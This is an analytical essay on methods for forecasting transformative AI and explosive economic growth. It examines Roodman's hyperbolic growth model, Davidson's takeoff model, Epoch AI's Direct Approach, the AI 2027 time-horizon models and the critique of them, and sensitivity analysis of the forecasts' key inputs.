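Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output over two million years as a sequence of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. The simplest version adds several exponential terms together:

output = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t) + …

A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for hundreds of thousands of years, and then dominate. The terms match the waves, or modes, of growth that followed toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson used the pattern of these modes to project when another might begin and how fast it would be. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Hanson suggested output would then double in a matter of days. But three modes contain only two transitions, which is very little to generalise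 from.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single rule, in which growth rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and s sets the scale. If B is 0, growth is constant. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date T:

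Y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

Roodman's full model adds a constant term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. A plague or a lucky invention therefore affects all later growth, and the model produces a range of possible histories.

For data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. Most of the actual record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median date at which GWP becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date.

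He did not expect infinite output, partly because the energy that reaches the Earth limits production. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy accelerated and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

The usual explanation for the acceleration is that everyone can use a new idea at once. More people found more ideas, which raised output, and the extra output supported more people. The bridging assumption is that this feedback, or an equivalent, will operate in the future.

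One forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because richer people were having fewer children. In an online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, one reader argued that models of early growth naturally stop working eventually, and that this needs no special explanation.

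### What Davidson took from the long record

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, is about whether AI could raise world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he says much of his early work on the report was analyzing Roodman's paper. By his reading, Roodman's model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

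Davidson found semi-endogenous models, like the one used to estimate returns to research, more plausible. In these models, even steady growth requires a growing population, so they can explain why growth has not risen since 1880. They also imply that growth would accelerate if more output again led to more people. AI workers could restore that feedback, since a richer economy can build more chips to run them.

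This argument requires AI to replace human researchers, but neither it nor the Full Takeoff Model depends on Roodman's value of B or his date. Davidson sets growth without AI at about 3% a year in the model, and any acceleration comes from automation. His takeoff forecast would be the same if ancient growth had been twice as fast, so the long-run growth record fails the counterfactual test as an input to that model.

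Davidson uses Roodman's data for comparison. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls a takeoff fast if the doubling time of world output falls by a factor of 4 or more from one doubling to the next, and slow if it falls by a factor of 2 or less. Between 1100 and 1913 the factor was 2 to 3. Davidson's best guess is that AI will cause the doubling time to fall by a factor of 3 or 4 a couple of times.

Roodman's date of 2047, which doesn't rely on estimates of the brain, is close to Cotra's median of 2052 and Davidson's of 2043. This agreement is weaker independent support than it might look, because it depends heavily on when he did the calculation. When he used data only up to 2000, his median was 2031, and another 19 years of data moved it to 2047.

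### Ancient data and a single acceleration

Ben Garfinkel has criticised attempts to predict explosive growth from the historical record. He objects that the ancient data are poor, that history contains few independent episodes of acceleration, and that the industrial revolution may have been a one-off event.

Roodman's account of his sources supports the objection about data. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year, at 1990 prices. The economic historian Angus Maddison's income estimates start at $467 in the year 1, and his only other estimate before 1500 is for the year 1000. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

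Before the year 1, the output series is almost entirely a population series. The available population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but they were often copied or adjusted from earlier figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The estimates of 20,000 people two million years ago and 125,000 one million years ago rest on different kinds of evidence. The lower figure comes from genetics and covers only the breeding population from which modern humans descend.

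Roodman tested how much such errors matter by giving the oldest observations a third as much weight as modern ones and by refitting the model with different data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Ancient output lowered, by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Ancient output raised, by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
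| From 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

So the date hardly depends on the level of ancient output. But the tests that lower or raise output change all the old figures in the same direction, so they don't show what would happen if errors differed from one millennium to the next. Such errors could create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

The ancient data matter more for the claim that growth has always risen with size. Davidson used Roodman's series to calculate how long output took to double in successive periods. The next table groups his figures. (The averages are calculations from his figures, and the steps between periods are only roughly doublings.)

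| Change between periods | Doubling time | Average shortening at each step |
|---|---|---|
| From 5000–3000 BCE to 200 BCE–1100 CE | 1,293 to 1,055 years | 1.04 times |
| From 200 BCE–1100 CE to 1870–1913 | 1,055 to 33 years | 2.4 times |
| From 1870–1913 to 2000–2019 | 33 to 19 years | 1.1 times |

With B at 0.55, each doubling should consistently take about two-thirds as long as the last. Instead, nearly all the acceleration in the table came between 1100 and 1913. Another jump plausibly came around the start of farming, before the table begins. Two jumps fit Hanson's separate modes at least as well as they fit a smooth rule, and they support Garfinkel's point about the number of episodes.

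Roodman also found problems when he checked his own model. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of its predictions. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while the four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman accepts that the model cannot fully explain an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

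The period since 1913 gives a very different forecast. The economy doubled about five times while its doubling time fell from 33 to 19 years, which implies a B of about 0.16. With that value, output would become infinite late in the 22nd century. This rough calculation uses just two periods and isn't a reliable forecast, but it shows that a date near 2050 depends on treating the industrial acceleration as part of a permanent rule. The line used for Roodman's forecast also implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged less than 4%.

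In reply, Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard growth models, output grows at a constant rate only if the economist assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If output can affect every input in the model, constant growth almost never occurs. US population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate between the 1820s and the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year, and he finds no simple theory that explains this. He also points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

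That is a good reason to keep some probability on a large change in growth, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the change will come. A forecaster who already models AI's effect on research shouldn't count Roodman's 2047 as a second estimate of the same date.

### Chip production and wartime munitions

Davidson's estimates of investment after "wake-up" use much shorter records. He assumes that demand for AI chips will then be so strong that only production limits their supply. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares four growth rates. (All the growth rates in the rest of this section are continuous, so 22% a year means doubling in just over three years.)

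| Source | Growth a year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% to 18% | 5% to 20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14% to 29% | 15% to 30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% |

He found semiconductor revenue least informative, because ordinary demand had limited it. He averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges and got 22%. The factory figure assumes that the number of factories can double in the two to five years it takes to build one, an assumption he considers aggressive.

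Wartime munitions are the most distant comparison because governments converted existing factories to make them, and nobody can convert a car plant to make advanced chips. Davidson lowered the range to allow for chips' more complicated supply chain. Removing munitions lowers the average only from 22% to 20% and raises the doubling time from about 3.2 to 3.5 years.

### Research after the Second World War

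To estimate how fast spending on hardware research could grow, Davidson looked at how fast the United States expanded research after the Second World War. Defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, civilian research 17% from 1950 to 1966, and space research 36% from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Research in other fields has typically grown 2% to 10% a year. He chose 17% without using a formula, and would be surprised by anything below 8% or above 35%.

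Davidson's evidence from the chip industry would support almost the same number. Between 2016 and 2021, research spending grew 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and 19% at the chip designer Nvidia, but only 4% to 5% at TSMC. If post-war research had grown half as fast, he could still have chosen 17% based on ASML and Nvidia, so the post-war comparison is better recorded as an illustration.

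The 17% also takes a long time to affect the forecast, because cumulative spending grows slowly at first when annual spending speeds up. Davidson calculates that cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth a year, and by then more than half of his simulated takeoffs would be over. A sudden doubling of research budgets would affect the forecast sooner. He thinks such a doubling is plausible but leaves it out, and he doubts that the field could use so much extra money productively.

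### Whether AI investment can replace the analogies

Cunningham and colleagues assume that the world's stock of AI chips triples every year, a continuously compounded rate of 110%. If they measure the stock by its computing power, some of that growth comes from better chips. Subtracting Cotra's 28% annual improvement in FLOP per dollar to account for this leaves about 80%. That is nearly four times Davidson's 22%, and he said he would be surprised by a rate above 40%.

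However, the two rates measure different things. AI chips can multiply quickly while they are a small part of the industry because manufacturers can switch production from other chips, so Davidson gave little weight to the growth of the AI chip market. His 22% is meant to describe the whole world's capacity to make more chips. A forecaster who raised it to 80% could count the same switch in production twice, unless they also lowered the growth of the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips.

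Forecasters can therefore drop the wartime analogy. Measured growth is a better guide to the near future, and the time needed to build factories is a better guide to what happens once AI chips take up most of the industry's capacity. For hardware research, forecasters can replace the post-war comparison with the chip companies' accounts, though Davidson's figures end in 2021 and need updating. Estimating how soon manufacturers will run out of other production to switch to AI chips requires evidence from the chip industry itself, not from munitions or space research.

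The rapid growth may also mean that developers have already begun the investment surge that Davidson delays until wake-up. If so, they will reach a given amount of effective compute earlier than he forecast, and they may use up much of the room to enlarge training runs before AI reaches 20% of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that using up this room would rule out a very fast takeoff in which one developer suddenly buys most of the world's new chips and makes its largest training run a hundred times bigger.

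## Auditing models that dropped the biological inputs

Some forecasters have tried to avoid using the brain and evolution as inputs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach takes the training requirement from measurements of how well language models predict text. The AI Futures Project takes it from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Neither forecast would change if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation were ten times higher. But both must extrapolate from measurements of existing AI to future AI, and the modellers did this by comparing AI with people.

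### How prediction error becomes a training requirement

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's framework has many free variables and makes predictions only about human-level AI, so nobody can check it against earlier milestones. They started instead from the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants that DeepMind fitted to its experiments. More parameters and data shrink the last two terms but leave E unchanged, which in theory is the unpredictability of human writing. If human-level performance meant reaching E, achieving it would take infinite computation. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* resolves this by placing human level slightly above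 E, but the forecaster still has to decide how far above.

Barnett and Besiroglu decide it with an imaginary test. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each of them is to write each token. For that judge, L − E is roughly the evidence that an average token provides. The evidence adds up, so a model with half the excess error can write about twice as much before the judge is sure. Human judges are slower, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they are slower by a constant factor, s. If a judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, the expected number of tokens is about

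k = 1.76 × s ÷ (L − E)

With an excess error of 0.1, an ideal judge needs about 18 tokens, and a judge who is fifty times slower needs about 880.

To get a training requirement, a forecaster chooses the length k at which the model's text should still pass as human, works out the error this allows, and uses the scaling law to find the computation that reaches it. With the values of α and β that Epoch AI uses, 0.34 and 0.28, excess error falls only as the 0.154th power of training compute. The requirement therefore rises as about the 6.5th power of k/s, and doubling the length of text takes about 90 times as much compute. (This and the other conversions from text length to compute below are calculations from the published formulas.)

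Epoch AI's interactive model, which uses this requirement, gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said these figures came from an extrapolation and were not its authors' overall views.

### Analogies left in the Direct Approach

The method assumes that a model whose work passes for an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a software project. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI has learned to program. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

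A program can play Go superbly without playing like a person, so a model doesn't have to imitate people to do a task well. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their compute estimate as an upper bound. Developers may need far less compute if they reward good results as well as training models to imitate people.

Even as an upper bound, the figure is only as reliable as the judge. A wrong step in a proof may be a few tokens among thousands, and an expert who overlooks it will pass a model that can't do the research. In the formula, a slower judge also lowers the training requirement. The values of s that give the lowest requirement are therefore the ones at which passing the test is the weakest evidence of competence.

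Nobody had reliable data on s, so Epoch AI polled its staff. The median answer was 53, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290. The requirement scales with the 6.5th power of s, so it varies by more than nine orders of magnitude across that range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and researchers would compare their performance with the ideal judge's. This would measure s for the models available at the time, but it would not show whether the same factor applies to models whose mistakes are much rarer and harder to spot.

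The required length also came from a poll. Epoch AI anchored it to the average scientific paper, which it puts at 5,600 tokens, because AI able to produce real scientific work would probably be transformative. This assumes that the length of the write-up measures the difficulty of the research, but a short paper may report years of experiments. In Cotra's framework, the effective horizon is likewise a single length that represents how hard the target task is.

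The staff's 80% range for the length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, nearly four times the average paper. The median answers from both polls give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP. Using the average paper's 5,600 tokens instead lowers it to about 10^31. The first figure matches Cotra's overall median, but this doesn't corroborate her estimate, because the match disappears when the text is the length of an ordinary paper. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, used the same method and concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world output. Under the same scaling law, requiring a text 30% shorter would reduce that to about 20 years.

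The scaling law is less reliable when extrapolated this far. DeepMind fitted it to internet text, not scientific papers. According to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI's researchers later tried to replicate it and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind presented. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E describes one architecture trained on one kind of data, and that people predict tokens worse than GPT models do. How well people predict tokens doesn't matter here, since the judge looks at what they write. The objection about E is stronger, because if part of the fitted floor comes from the architecture, a judge could detect the model more easily than the formula implies, and the true requirement for imitation is higher.

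Epoch AI made two further adjustments by judgement. To turn an upper bound into an estimate, it multiplied the bound's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which lowers a requirement of 10^35 to about 10^32. For algorithmic progress, it multiplied the rate measured in computer vision by another factor from a staff poll, with a median of about two-thirds in the published specification. Cotra and Davidson had also slowed a rate from image classification, so this analogy between branches of AI remained after the brain was removed from the model.

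The Direct Approach is still easier to improve than Biological Anchors. Researchers can measure how well judges detect AI text, and Barnett and Besiroglu suggested checking whether the method gives the compute that noughts and crosses, chess and Go actually took. They acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet tested it.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Forecasters also use a stricter version that requires 80%.

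The group's first timelines model accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two versions, the forecasters started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose a horizon for a superhuman coder and calculated when the trend would reach it. They then added some months for such an AI to become cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

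Eli Lifland chose a required horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola chose 1.5 months. From 15 minutes, 1.5 months of work is about 10 doublings away and ten years is about 16. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, these take 45 and 73 months. But the forecasters gave roughly equal probability to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve the same distances take 29 and 37 months, so an eightyfold disagreement about the requirement changes the date by only eight months. (These figures leave out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.)

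### The dispute over the curve

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the model's code and objected mainly to the faster curve. It can be written as

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−6.6)

H₀ is the initial horizon, T₀ the initial doubling time and α the 10% reduction. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α, or 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 if the initial horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years. The original model nevertheless included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

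The modellers' main argument for the curve was that people need few extra skills to go from week-long tasks to year-long ones. This is an analogy between how human skills grow and how AI skills will grow. The critique objects that language models depend on training data, and that there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve. In the critique, titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to them, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In six stories that arguably fit the data, the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Running the original model backwards also implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Nikola's own estimate of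 AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

According to the critique, there is another problem in the more complicated version of the model, which starts from the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code did not use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates directly. Lifland said that the curve had informed these dates and that he had then adjusted them by judgement. Anyone tracing an input should therefore check that the simulation uses the trend shown in the write-up.

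Lifland replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model well, withdrew one argument for the faster curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the curve itself, arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. They accepted that more empirical support would be desirable, but thought that a model limited to what the data could support would have to omit highly relevant factors. titotal replied that the curve takes AI from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 10,000 years in about five weeks, and asked what could cause this when compute, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

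*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a model must match past data. titotal is right that the data alone do not favour Lifland and Kokotajlo's faster-than-exponential curve. A steady exponential is also a choice, and they were entitled to doubt it. But their choice of the faster curve rests on a comparison with people, so a forecast that uses it is not a plain extrapolation of METR's measurements.

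### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project published a more detailed successor, *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It presents benchmark trends as better evidence about the compute needed for AGI than comparisons with the brain, which it says the Full Takeoff Model and GATE still use. The new model also has a training requirement, which is the effective compute at which the extrapolated time horizon reaches the required value. A user could replace that requirement with Cotra's 10^35 FLOP and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

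The model simulates how quickly an AI company's effective compute grows towards the requirement for an automated coder, defined as AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff while using no more than 5% of its compute. Growth slows as the company runs into limits on chips, investment and energy, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding. Once the company has an automated coder, progress depends mostly on AI's research taste, which the group estimates from the range of human ability.

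With Lifland's median parameters, the new model moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, partly because the earlier model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from including the compute needed for experiments. New evidence about AI affected the forecast much less than these corrections did.

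The faster curve remains in the median case, though users can switch it off. When Kokotajlo switched it off and kept his other parameters, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it arrived in 2030 even without the faster curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter controlling the curve could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter, and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

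Part of the difficulty is that "time horizon" has two meanings. Kokotajlo argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must become infinite. He takes a horizon of a month to mean that a company would do better hiring a person for tasks much longer than that and using the AI for much shorter ones. METR measures how often a model succeeds but doesn't compare that with how often people do. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon on METR's measure. The modellers acknowledged this in their 2025 write-up. The argument for an infinite horizon therefore uses a different definition from the data. A reader on AI Futures Project's blog added that an AI needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime, which is finite.

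### The required horizon

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly for other reasons, including a switch to a newer version of METR's task suite (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of the change.

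Nobody has observed the required horizon. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, eight doublings beyond eight hours. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years of progress at the recent rate.

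The required horizon is a judgement, expressed as a length of time, about how far AI must progress on tidy benchmark tasks before it can handle untidy work. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, while programmers deal with vague requests, old code and colleagues who change their minds. Lifland had set his requirement as high as ten years partly to allow for such differences, so a required horizon of one year doesn't mean that programmers' projects last a year.

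Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, if good studies had measured it every six months. That would require fewer assumptions, because the studies would measure engineers' actual work. A forecaster would still have to decide how large a speed-up implies that a company no longer needs its programmers.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The time horizon also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a consistent way. Davidson's comparison of brain sizes depended on a similar one, that AI would learn tasks in roughly the same order as people. METR has much better evidence for its assumption, since AI models fail more often on its longer tasks. But the relation between human time and AI success varies with the kind of task.

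Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four, and considers a factor above 100 plausible. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the recent rate. The same AI could therefore look about a year and a half closer to automating coding if METR had chosen different tasks. In the discussion of titotal's critique, one commenter argued that forecasting, writing or graphic design tasks would also give drastically different curves.

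Human time isn't a consistent unit even within METR's suite. Kokotajlo understood that METR had used more skilled people to time the longer tasks. If so, an hour on a long task represents more work than an hour on a short one, which would distort the slope of the trend as well as its level. He guessed that this made little difference in practice. The people METR timed were also often unfamiliar with the tasks, and the critique points out that experts doing familiar work would finish sooner, which would shorten AI's time horizon.

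These problems matter less for a forecast of the next year or two, because a biased measure can still show steady growth. They matter more when a forecaster needs the exact point at which the horizon is long enough. One could reduce the dependence on human time by fitting separate trends for easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks and checking whether they imply similar dates.

The table sets out what each model replaced and what it put there instead.

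| Model | Analogy removed | Analogy left | Judgement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Computation of the brain and of evolution | Text that passes as human shows human competence; length of a paper measures difficulty of research; progress in computer vision predicts progress towards transformative AI | Speed of human judges and length of text, both from staff polls; reduction by 5/7 |
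| *AI 2027* timelines model | Brain-based training requirement | Human working time measures difficulty for AI; AI, like people, needs few new skills for longer projects | Required horizon of 1.5 months or ten years; doublings 10% shorter each time; dates for matching the best human on RE-Bench |
| AI Futures Model | Brain-based training requirement | Human working time measures difficulty for AI; AI's past movement through the human range predicts its research taste | Kokotajlo's required horizon of three years, later one; strength of the faster curve |

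## Measuring how much each input moves the forecast

To find out how much an analogy matters to a forecast, a modeller has to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the input that depends on the analogy and seeing how the result changes. This is necessary because a badly supported number may hardly affect the forecast, while a small error in a well-measured one can move it by years.

### Ways to test an input

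The simplest method is to change one input and leave the others alone. In the round-number version of Cotra's equation, a requirement of 10^33 FLOP comes within reach in 2040. Raising the requirement to 10^34 FLOP moves the date to 2042, and lowering it to 10^32 moves it to 2037. The method is easy to use and understand, but how important an input appears depends on how far the modeller changes it. It also misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

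A modeller can instead vary all the inputs at once in a Monte Carlo simulation, and then ask how much of the variation in dates comes from each:

share of input X = Var(E[T | X]) ÷ Var(T)

T is the date of arrival, and E[T | X] is the average of T over all the runs in which X has a particular value. If this average changes a lot as X changes, X has a large share.

For example, suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and that effective compute grows by 0.39 OOMs a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Uncertainty about the requirement contributes about 7.7 years to the standard deviation of the date, and uncertainty about growth contributes about 3.8 years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the requirement accounts for roughly 80% of the total variance. If the forecaster had entered growth as a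 fixed number, its share would be zero, even if the number was badly wrong.

The shares are also hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, because part of the variation comes from them jointly and there is no single correct way to divide it. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas of AI, and a medium one between investment growth and a low training requirement. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which makes extreme results too common. Correlation is another reason to vary all the inputs from one domain together. For example, testing the training requirement and the gap separately understates the influence of the brain analogy, which affects both.

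Another method is to find how far an input has to move before it crosses a threshold that changes the conclusion. The returns to software research, r, have a threshold at 1, below which progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down instead of accelerating. An average over the range of r would hide this threshold.

### What an order of magnitude costs

If effective compute grows by g OOMs a year, each additional OOM in the training requirement delays the forecast by 1/g years. The table applies this rule to three growth rates. Its last column shows the delay if the brain's computation is a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's estimate, which raises the requirement by 3.6 OOMs when α is 0.8.

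| Growth in effective compute per year | OOMs per year | Years per additional OOM | Delay from a hundredfold higher brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 | 9 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 | 6.5 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 1.0 | 3.5 years |

The first rate comes from the round-number version of Cotra's equation. The other two come from Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, which gives 3.6-fold as the growth Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7-fold as the actual growth. But Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation alone, which he multiplies by a threefold gain from algorithms to get 10.7. The 3.6-fold expectation may therefore be a mistake, and the two forecasters may have underestimated growth by more than he says.

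An analogy with the brain matters less when compute grows quickly, but only while the rapid growth lasts. Suppose that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 10^28 FLOP in 2025 until 2030, and then by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the rate that Davidson expected once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips. Each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the forecast by about a year up to roughly 10^33 FLOP, and by two and a half years beyond that. A forecaster who is sure that the requirement is below 10^33 FLOP can therefore largely ignore disputes about the brain, but they still matter to one who thinks it might be 10^38.

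Davidson's comparison of his model with Biological Anchors shows a similar change in the cost of an OOM.

| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Date from Biological Anchors | Date from the Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

In Biological Anchors, each additional order of magnitude in the requirement delays the forecast date by 2.3 years between the first two rows and by 4 years between the last two, because spending reaches its ceiling. In the Full Takeoff Model, the delay is 2 years throughout. But Davidson also widened the gap from row to row, which brings AGI sooner in his model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the requirement.

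### Davidson's ranking

Davidson moved each input from its "conservative" value to its "aggressive" one, keeping the others fixed, and ranked the inputs by their importance for takeoff speed:

1. The training requirement for AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which determines how much faster research goes when the effort doubles
4. The returns to software research
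5. How much easier it is to automate hardware and software research than the rest of the economy
6. How much unautomated tasks hold back research
7. How far developers can reduce the training requirement by letting AI think for longer

The first input comes mostly from biology, the second comes partly from biology, and the sixth relies on evidence from other industries. So analogies supply much of what matters most in the model. But an input's rank depends on the range of values it is given as well as on the equations, and the training requirement has an exceptionally wide range. It would have ranked lower if Davidson had been more confident about it.

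A low requirement limits the size of the gap. It also means that developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20% mark, so they can cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

Davidson also repeated his Monte Carlo simulation with a different distribution for the requirement, which had a median of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36.

| Percentile | AGI date, median requirement 10^36 | AGI date, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff in years, 10^36 | Takeoff in years, 10^31 |
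|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 OOMs brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or 1.9 years per OOM. The 10th percentile moves by less than three years, while the 80th moves by 26. The biological estimate therefore has little effect on the earliest plausible arrival dates for AGI, but a large effect on the chance that it takes until the second half of the century.

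These tests don't measure the effect of factors the model leaves out. Davidson estimates that the forecast would shorten by about 6 years if the model included the work done by AI systems before AGI, and by about 5 more if it let developers make up for a smaller training run by running the trained model for longer. Each has about as much effect as changing the training requirement by two or three orders of magnitude. He also used his judgment to adjust his takeoff forecast for things the model doesn't represent. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and lengthened takeoff in general by about 30% to allow for practical delays.

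### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If the training requirement stays the same, widening the gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. With the endpoint fixed, the gap can widen only if the 20% mark moves down, so AI becomes useful earlier and has longer to speed up the research that leads to AGI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of the model, likewise attributes its earlier dates to the work done by AI systems before AGI.

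In a simplified example, developers start at 10^28 effective FLOP and need 10^36. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by 1 order of magnitude a year because AI helps with the research.

| Gap | Years until the 20% mark | Takeoff | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 12 | 2 years | 14 |
| 4 OOMs | 8 | 4 years | 12 |
| 6 OOMs | 4 | 6 years | 10 |

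Without help from AI, all three cases would take 16 years. This is why Davidson thinks avoiding AGI until after 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement and a narrow gap. Changing either input alone would not reveal this.

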